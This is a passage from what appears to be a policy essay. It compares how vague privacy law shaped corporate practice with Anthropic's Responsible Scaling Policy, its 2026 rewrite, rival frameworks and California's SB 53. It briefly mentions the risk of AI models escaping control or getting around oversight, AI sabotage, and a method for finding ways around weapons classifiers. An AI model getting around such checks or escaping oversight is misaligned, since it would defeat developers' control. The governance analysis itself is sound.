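| Germany | Mostly advised companies on how to apply a broad statute | Works councils, which represent employees | Much the same, often slightly more developed |
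| France | Ran a registration system and issued detailed guidance | Little consistent pressure from outside | Uneven attention, with a focus on formal requirements |
| Spain | Publicly penalised breaches of formal requirements | Consumer groups, mainly over missing consent | A central and mostly legal staff |

Bamberger and Mulligan trace the difference to who had to interpret the law. French and Spanish regulators decided what it meant and told companies which forms to file and which consents to record, so a company gained little from employing an expert who thought about anything else. German regulators could not issue binding rules for private companies, so the companies had to work out for themselves what the law required of a new product. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan conclude more generally that companies in countries with more rule-bound systems developed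 compliance procedures instead of building privacy practices into the business.

French and Spanish officers worked under more detailed rules, but they often told the interviewers that full compliance was sometimes impossible, however hard they tried. German officers were confident that they complied. A French officer who had worked in the other countries thought that officers in each country meant different things by "compliance". To the Germans, it meant running a good programme, which a company can do, whereas the French and Spanish relied more on formalities as proof. A long list of formal duties can leave a company in more doubt about whether it has broken the law than a general duty to behave reasonably.

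The German result has other explanations. German law requires companies above a certain size to appoint a data protection officer, and protects that officer's job and access to senior management. Works councils have a legal say in how employers monitor staff, which gives them a reason to ask about data. Several officers also mentioned the use of personal records under the Nazis. None of this has much to do with vagueness, and the duty to appoint an officer is itself a clear rule. The officers also said that they had gained influence after breaches, penalties and bad publicity, while the statute that created their position had stayed the same.

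Britain is a further difficulty for the idea that leaving companies room to interpret the law is enough to produce strong privacy departments. According to research that Bamberger and Mulligan cite, Britain, like Germany, relied more on self-regulation than other parts of the EU did. Yet in an interview with the privacy scholar Solove, they placed British, French and Spanish companies behind the leading American and German ones, and said that British privacy leads came from lower levels of management. By the time of the book, they had carried out more than 100 interviews, but these covered only five countries with many differences between them. That is too few to settle the question, and they called the lessons of their European study tentative.

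### What engineers and outside lawyers said

In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) asked whether the officers' ideas reached the people who build products. He spent 16 months in 2016 and 2017 interviewing nearly 80 technologists, from programmers at start-ups to current and former staff of Google and Facebook. He also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms. The article draws on interviews with 40 of these people. Waldman found perhaps a third of his interviewees through other interviewees and many of the rest at technology conferences. Like Bamberger and Mulligan, he does not treat his sample as representative.

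The engineers had a much narrower idea of privacy than the privacy officers did. Some thought it meant telling users what would happen to their data, and others thought it meant security. One engineer summed up his colleagues' view as "if I encrypt the data, it's private". Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case in a five-minute talk. Several had never met anyone from a privacy team. When a privacy question came up during a project, the engineers settled it themselves, usually in a hurry.

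The lawyers Waldman interviewed mostly equated privacy with notice and choice, because that was what they found in the statutes and the FTC's settlements. One law firm partner told him that she wrote privacy policies for the FTC, since nobody else read them. She had learned from years of enforcement against broken promises to draft promises that the FTC could not fault. This did not necessarily mean that her clients handled data more carefully, and most of the lawyers had little contact with the engineers who would know.

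Waldman's interviews do not refute the earlier ones, because the two studies sampled different groups. Bamberger and Mulligan chose companies for their reputation and spoke to some engineers there, while Waldman's interviewees included people from start-ups that had hardly thought about privacy. He concludes only that the officers' vision had not yet spread through the industry. But his results suggest that vagueness affects people differently depending on their job. Privacy officers gained influence because nobody else could say what the standard meant. Engineers who did not know what it meant had nothing definite to build, so they fell back on encryption, which they understood.

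He also reports that companies which had faced strong regulatory action were more successful at building privacy into their products, and he takes this as an argument for tougher FTC enforcement. This fits what the privacy officers said, but his account of Google is less encouraging. Google set up a privacy team in 2010 after several failures. The FTC brought a case over its social network Buzz in 2011, and in 2012 the company paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser. Yet former employees said the team looked at products late in the design process and mainly wanted to know whether someone could hack them. "Privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead," a manager told one of them. Enforcement had produced a team and a procedure, but by these accounts it had done little to change how engineers designed products.

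### What companies did when the law became more detailed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the old directive in May 2018, two years after its adoption. It applied directly in every member state, gave people specific rights over their data and allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. It also left much open to interpretation. For example, a company may process data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests do not override, and lawyers could disagree about what that covered.

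Companies made many of their visible changes close to the GDPR deadline. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2019), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, monitored 6,579 popular websites across the EU from December 2017 to October 2018. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6 percent updated it around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The share with a cookie notice rose from about 46 percent in January to 62 percent. Improvements slowed noticeably after May. Since the law had been expected for two years, these changes look more like preparation for a known date than hedging against unknown requirements.

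Websites also changed what they did with data, but part of the change did not last. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators were watching most closely. This suggests that websites cut back while they were unsure how strictly regulators would enforce the law, then resumed using vendors where enforcement seemed unlikely. Websites may also have dropped some vendors temporarily while those vendors worked on their own compliance.

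Companies also kept less data, which was a larger and less visible change. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU companies with similar US ones. After the GDPR, the EU companies stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than the comparison predicted. Interviews and published policies could not have revealed these reductions. They are the best reason to doubt the impression from the French and Spanish interviews that detailed law produces only paperwork.

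Companies often met the GDPR's consent requirements in form only. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8 percent met the minimum conditions they derived from European law. Many made it easier to accept tracking than to refuse it. Until regulators ruled on a particular design, companies could read the law leniently, much as Raskolnikov expects tax advisers to do.

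In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR took effect and six months after. They found that sites outside the law's reach also cut their connections to outside technology companies. Some of their owners may have been hedging because they were unsure whether the law applied to them. Others may have found it cheaper to run one version of a site for everybody, or used vendors that had changed their products.

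Microsoft and Facebook made different choices about users outside the EU. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would offer the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide. Until then, most Facebook users outside North America had contracts with its Irish subsidiary. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to contracts with its US company. It said that it would apply the same privacy controls everywhere, but the move made it harder for those users to rely on European law if Facebook broke that promise.

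At least one German company had argued over the same question before the GDPR. Its data protection officer told Bamberger and Mulligan that the company was writing internal rules for sending data abroad and had to decide whether to protect only European data. Some board members objected that going beyond the law could harm the business. The chief executive asked how the company could explain to a customer in Africa why it treated his data with less respect. The officer remembered this as the first time the board had discussed privacy as a question of values as well as law. Everyone in the room knew that the stricter option was voluntary, so legal doubt did not affect the decision.

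### How far the comparison with AI goes

Privacy policies, like frontier safety frameworks, began as voluntary promises and later became compulsory for some companies. Neither shows outsiders what staff do. If the comparison holds, a vague duty of care should raise the standing of safety teams inside AI developers, because executives would need someone to tell them what reasonable care means. Waldman's interviews suggest, however, that this higher standing might have little effect on the work of engineers who have to finish a model and have no clear test for it to pass.

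US companies began to take privacy seriously after a regulator started bringing cases and continued for years. No US agency had built a similar record on frontier safety by December 2026, although the FTC had opened inquiries into AI developers that year. In this respect, developers were closer to the companies Smith studied in 1994, which faced vague law and no active enforcer, and had little interest in privacy. But many of the developers' staff and founders were already worried about AI's risks, for reasons unrelated to the law.

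Privacy officers also had the support of an organised profession. Their main association had more than 12,000 members by 2013 and offered training and certification. Officers at rival companies shared their methods freely because, one of them said, protecting personal information was worth more to the industry as a whole than to any single company. AI safety researchers have their own norms and publish a lot of their work. But AI developers are racing to release models, so they have more reason to worry about what their rivals are doing than a retailer with a good privacy programme does.

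Unlike the worst AI harms, data breaches are common, and companies can survive most of them. Each breach led to news coverage, and sometimes to an investigation and a settlement, from which other privacy officers could learn what to avoid. The worst AI harms would be rare and very large, so developers cannot rely on other companies' recent incidents to learn about them. Developers can learn something about security from smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face hack, but hardly anything about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

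Finally, the privacy officers who said vague law had improved their companies' practices worked for companies with good reputations on privacy. The same law may have had no effect on less careful companies, or may have given them an excuse to do less. This matters less for frontier AI, which has so few developers that a study of the leaders would cover much of the industry. Such a study would still need to include the engineers who run the tests, since a head of safety may be as far removed from their daily work as the privacy officers were from the work of the programmers in Waldman's study.

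## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the frameworks modelled on it

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, before the United States or the EU had a law on frontier models. Anthropic hoped that lawmakers would borrow from the policy, so its history is a good test of norm-shaping. California, New York and the EU did borrow from it, but in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the policy's best-known promise, to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind.

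### What the first version promised

The policy, like the frameworks that followed it, consisted of if-then rules that tied a model's capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic specified ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones, but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. The rules covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

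Under rules like these, a company whose safeguards are not ready has to pause until they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the RSP.

The promise had an exception for what rivals might do, which Anthropic widened in October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes both versions. The 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The 2024 version applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, though it said it would also press the US government to regulate.

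Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop on its own if it had to, and few noticed the exception in a footnote.

### The hope of influencing the law

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an employee of the company. By his account, the policies were meant to push developers to get safeguards ready in time, to try out practices that a law could later require, and to help people agree on which risks were serious. He hoped that voluntary practice would become a floor for regulation if political will was strong, but it might be the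 best anyone could get if political will was weak.

Karnofsky also points out that these policies appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most prominent researchers, had publicly warned of catastrophe a few months earlier. A British summit on AI safety and President Biden's executive order followed within two months.

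When regulation seems likely, an ambitious promise puts a developer at less of a disadvantage, because the developer can expect the law to hold its rivals to something similar before long. Anthropic wrote in version 2.1 of its policy that it hoped the policy would inform regulators about best practices. The same timing would have suited a company that wanted to prevent a law, but that company would more likely have presented its policy as a reason not to legislate.

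Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim, but he wrote this in 2026 while defending the pause's removal, so he had a reason to play down its importance. METR's 2023 introduction to responsible scaling policies partly supports him. METR suggested that a cautious developer might carry on if reckless rivals would not stop, provided it had first pressed hard for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its staff, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe.

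### What lawmakers copied and what staff did

In its post explaining version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic and describe the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

Lawmakers did not make the pause a legal requirement. Karnofsky observed in February 2026 that no government had come close to requiring a pause or any specific, ambitious safeguard. He concluded that in the political climate of the time, legislators found it much easier to require what companies already did. The Senate draft of that September went further, with its power to block unsafe models. Unlike DuPont's pledge on CFCs, Anthropic's promise to pause did little to make pausing look affordable, because the company never had to pause.

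The policy seems to have changed practice inside Anthropic even though no law required it. To meet ASL-3, the company built classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached that level of protection without something like the RSP, because so many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. Engineers had to keep the classifiers' running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same checks.

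A published goal and a designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, gave these teams a reason to cooperate. US privacy officers gained influence in much the same way, although they were interpreting a vague law, while Anthropic had written its own standard. Karnofsky is an insider describing his own project, but he is unsure whether the classifiers were worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on stolen model weights drew attention away from ordinary security.

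Anthropic also loosened the policy when it proved awkward to follow. Anthropic (2026) reports in the policy's version history that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months because, the company said, rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company gave technical reasons for both changes, but both also made the policy easier to meet. The October version came out within weeks of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, though work on such a large rewrite had probably begun before the veto.

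### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No general promise, only a promise to delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
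| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | A promise | Still a promise, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft of weights by states | A promise, once models could dramatically speed up AI progress | A recommendation to the industry |
| A written case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | A promise, once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher | A recommendation to the industry, with a higher threshold for AI research |
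| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals with progress updates, but no "hard commitments" |
| Risk Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report every three to six months on the overall risk from all released models and the riskiest internal ones |
| Outside review of risk assessments | Input from outside experts | A published review, compulsory only in narrow conditions |

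Anthropic still promises to delay in two nearly opposite situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is under control, and Anthropic's own safeguards are not yet as good. It promises no delay in the situation it expects to face, a close race in which some developers are careless. It also promises a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but not to hold back a model in the meantime.

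Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did not match it, whereas it now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if rivals do better or fall well behind. As written, both versions depended on competitors, but under the old one Anthropic would have had to announce that it was lowering its standard.

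The new Risk Reports preserve some of that accountability. If Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose the risk anyway, it must explain how it compares with those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the report relies heavily on that argument, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve it. Outside review is required only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits information an expert would need to judge the risk.

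Anthropic also changed the list of dangers, adding sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on heavily and dropping radiological and nuclear weapons. The old policy had kept cyberattacks under assessment without setting a threshold, and the new one left them out. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain the removals.

The update did not weaken safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. They also point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

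### Why Anthropic rewrote it

Anthropic's main explanation is a collective action problem: if it stopped to build safeguards while others kept going, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says some of the old requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. RAND, a research institute, has said the highest security level it defines for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

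The legal outlook is part of this explanation. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, the world would recognise the danger and governments would help with safeguards that no company could provide alone. In effect, its most demanding commitments would apply when it expected to have the law's support. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing an "anti-regulatory political climate", and Karnofsky says its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher levels within two years.

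Karnofsky denies that a fresh loss of hope in regulation prompted the rewrite. He had been pushing for it since February 2025, about a year before the policy changed, and by 2026 he no longer considered the poor prospects for regulation new. The legal outlook could still have had a slower influence, because February 2025 was five months after the veto of SB 1047 and one month after President Trump revoked Biden's order.

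Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the old policy's design. It attached such a heavy penalty to crossing a threshold that staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed it. He could feel that pressure, though he does not think staff made unreasonable calls. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, and that its judgements were more subjective than it would like. The higher security goals were also so far out of reach that they did little to guide anyone's work. Karnofsky compares this to running a race, where trying to beat your own best time makes you run harder than trying to break the world record.

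The old design also assumed that danger would become obvious, and so far it has not. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused during this long period of doubt would look alarmist, and that its rivals would take advantage. Williams and Freund see more value in the old promise, because a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

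Anthropic may also have dropped its commitment to pause in order to reduce its legal risk. By February 2026 California law required developers to publish a framework, which gave them a new reason to avoid promises they might break. Version 3.0 keeps legal compliance in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, and uses its own definition of catastrophic risk instead of California's. Lawyers would probably approve of both choices. But neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky gives legal exposure as a reason for dropping the pause, and Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite seven months before Newsom signed the California law, SB 53. The law may have affected how Anthropic arranged its documents, but there is little sign that it led Anthropic to drop the pause.

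Cost and competition therefore explain more than legal doubt does, but they mattered partly because no law bound Anthropic's rivals. A statute that imposed the higher safeguards on every US developer would have removed much of the disadvantage of keeping the promise, though not the technical difficulty or the competition from abroad. Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it appeared to be doing in early 2026.

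The rewrite might affect the chances of a law being passed. Karnofsky accepts that regulators could dismiss the industry recommendations as empty talk, since the company that wrote them would not follow them unilaterally. They could also conclude that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation. He thinks both readings are mostly true.

### How other developers' frameworks treat rivals

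OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards depend on what rivals did before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the level of risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also said the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

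Google DeepMind's clause was broader and had fewer conditions. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not say what a rival would have to do to trigger a change, or that it would announce the change. Anthropic's version 3.0 is closer to this than to OpenAI's approach, although Anthropic lists some safeguards that it will keep regardless of what other developers do.

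All of these clauses require a developer to know what its rivals are doing, which it often cannot. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether its own conditions apply. A rival may be internally testing a model that outsiders have not heard of, with safeguards they cannot check. A law that required reports to a regulator could supply some of that information. Without one, a developer that wants to relax its safeguards has to rely on its own judgement of its competitors, and it has a commercial interest in judging them harshly.

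A comparison of twelve frameworks suggests that the commitment to pause development had never spread widely. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and respond to risks, and who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on acceptable risk or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

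The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, so the rewrite cannot explain the low scores. Other developers had adopted the RSP's format without its most demanding promise. The study graded documents, not what staff do. Karnofsky no longer expects much from competition over the wording of policies. He hopes companies will instead feel pressure to match the quality of each other's Risk Reports and publicly visible safeguards.

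### From the rewrite to December 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause even where the policy did not require it, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, requires the company to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. It also allows Anthropic to show the complete report to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance would have seen it.

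The July version also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The second test excludes cases where AI tools greatly accelerate research but other factors slow it by as much. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. Because compulsory outside review depends on this threshold, the change also makes that requirement narrower. Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page.

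Anthropic has kept up the new practices so far. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that found ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic had rated its chances of success as only moderate, which suggests that the goal was not trivial, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

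Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic slowed down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve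 safety*.

Amodei did not say that the policy had forced Anthropic to slow down. A developer can evidently weaken a promise and later take more care than the promise requires. The public evidence for the training delay is the company's own statement, made less than two weeks after its stock market debut.

Amodei presented these measures as a model for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. He described Anthropic's voluntary measures, which included giving METR's staff employee-like access, as a first step towards following that framework. According to Lotz, Amodei also wants any federal law to mainly set a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. This is the stronger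 advocacy that Williams and Freund had asked for, and it is nearly a textbook case of norm-shaping.

The timing fits too. Anthropic made its boldest promise in 2023, when regulation looked likely, and cut it back when regulation looked unlikely. It took on new restraints in the autumn of 2026, as senators negotiated over a power to block unsafe models and Democrats won Congress. But Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The Hugging Face hack had also made security a public issue. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want a law. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a legal limit on the pace would make its rivals slow down too.

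## California's SB 53: when a published framework becomes a legal duty

Anthropic hoped that lawmakers would borrow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and California's lawmakers did so in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Each developer writes its own framework, so it can comply by promising less in it as well as by taking more care.

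### What the law requires

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large frontier developers" must have a framework. These are covered companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The act deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

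| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers | Publish it, follow it and review it every year; publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish basic facts about each new or substantially modified model on release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Internal use | Large developers | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used in-house, normally every three months |
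| Incidents | All frontier developers | Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| Honesty | All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Do not punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the act; large developers must also offer an anonymous channel |

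A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The act does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

Only the state attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. The same cap applies whether a developer fails to produce a required report or ignores its framework just before a disaster.

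SB 53 made clear what developers have to publish, but it left them as unsure as before about how much care a court would expect. It has no equivalent of the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It also does not provide a safe harbour, because a developer that complies with it still has all its duties under other laws.

### How voluntary practice became law

The California Assembly's analysis of an early draft of SB 53 quotes Newsom's veto message, in which he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he convened a group of experts to advise on them.

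The legislature then used the existing frameworks to argue for the new bill. The act's findings state that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently. The voluntary frameworks showed that developers could meet such a duty, and the differences between them gave legislators a reason to make it compulsory, even if some developers had published theirs to forestall a law.

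Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed, and that without a law developers could face growing incentives "to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". It contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Supporting a bill close to its own practice and criticising one further away is what norm-shaping would predict. But Anthropic also asked for more than the bill contained, including greater detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules, both of which would have bound Anthropic too.

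OpenAI mainly asked for fewer separate sets of rules. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final act contains a much narrower version, which lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. After Newsom signed the act, Meta called it a positive step.

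Encode, a small nonprofit, was one of three groups that the California Legislature lists as sponsors of SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, alleged that OpenAI had used intimidation to undermine the bill while legislators were debating it, with its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that the company wanted to know why Encode had backed Musk in that case. If Calvin is right, OpenAI was resisting a law that would mostly have required it to keep doing what it already did, which suggests that it valued the freedom to stop.

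### The incentive to promise less

In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm can reduce its expected damages only by taking more care. Under SB 53, a large developer can also reduce its legal risk by changing what its published framework promises, because it breaks the law when it doesn't follow that framework. A developer that promises to test a model every three months risks a violation whenever a test runs late, a risk it can mostly avoid by promising to test "regularly" instead. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, which might have counted as a violation under SB 53 if the deadline had been in the framework the law requires.

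The fines alone are too small to have much effect on a developer's decisions. If a framework contains 40 specific commitments and staff have a 5 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year, the company can expect two violations and at most $2 million in penalties. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $20 billion in early 2026, and at that rate it would take in $2 million in less than an hour. Bad publicity, an investigation or having an admitted violation used against it in someone else's lawsuit would each cost a company more than the fines. Company lawyers also tend to want to avoid any breach of a statute, whatever the fine.

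Some of the act's other rules discourage weak promises. A developer's framework must cover all ten subjects, and the developer must publicly explain why it made any material change. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything else a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company therefore risks breaking the law if it writes a vague framework for the state but advertises a strict policy it does not intend to follow. If it means what it writes but later falls short, the good-faith exception probably protects it.

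People disagree about whether the law should have set minimum standards. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, says the law's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, replies that the companies should not write the standards either. She writes for the Midas Project, which tracks developers' safety policies, and prefers the financial accounting model, in which an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. California could not have copied that model in 2025, because no such body existed for AI.

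### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to serve as its framework under SB 53, though it could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said in its announcement that the new document would also cover "other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company thought best practice should be, even where that differed from the law.

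| | Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in December 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Binding under SB 53 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyberattacks under assessment, with no threshold | The same weapons; cyberattacks; sabotage by AI and loss of control |
| If a model crosses a threshold | Specified safeguards, or a pause | Tiers of risk and a description of safeguards |
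| If Anthropic changes it | No legal duty to explain | A published justification within 30 days |

Gallagher calls the Frontier Compliance Framework significantly thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. In her view, Anthropic made its enforceable commitments vague and kept its detailed ones where nobody could enforce them. This is what one would expect given the incentive in SB 53, since the company with the most specific policy had the most to gain by keeping that policy outside the law.

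But the compliance document covered more dangers than the voluntary one. Its list closely follows the act's definition of catastrophic risk. When Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, but the document it had published for the state still covered them. SB 53 seems to have made Anthropic cover a broader set of dangers while leaving it free to decide what to do about them.

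In December Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". Two months later the company dropped its general promise to pause, which was outside the framework that the law protects.

The order of events does not show that SB 53 caused this, since Karnofsky was already pushing for the rewrite before the act passed. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the law would have allowed the same change as long as the company published a justification, and it published several long ones anyway. Keeping the two documents separate probably mattered more for everyday compliance, because missing a target in the voluntary policy would not automatically violate the law.

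### Alleged breaches at other developers

Most frameworks were already vague before SB 53, as the low grades from Stelling, Murray and colleagues suggest. The law is therefore unlikely to have made frameworks vaguer across the industry, and most developers had little need for a separate legal version.

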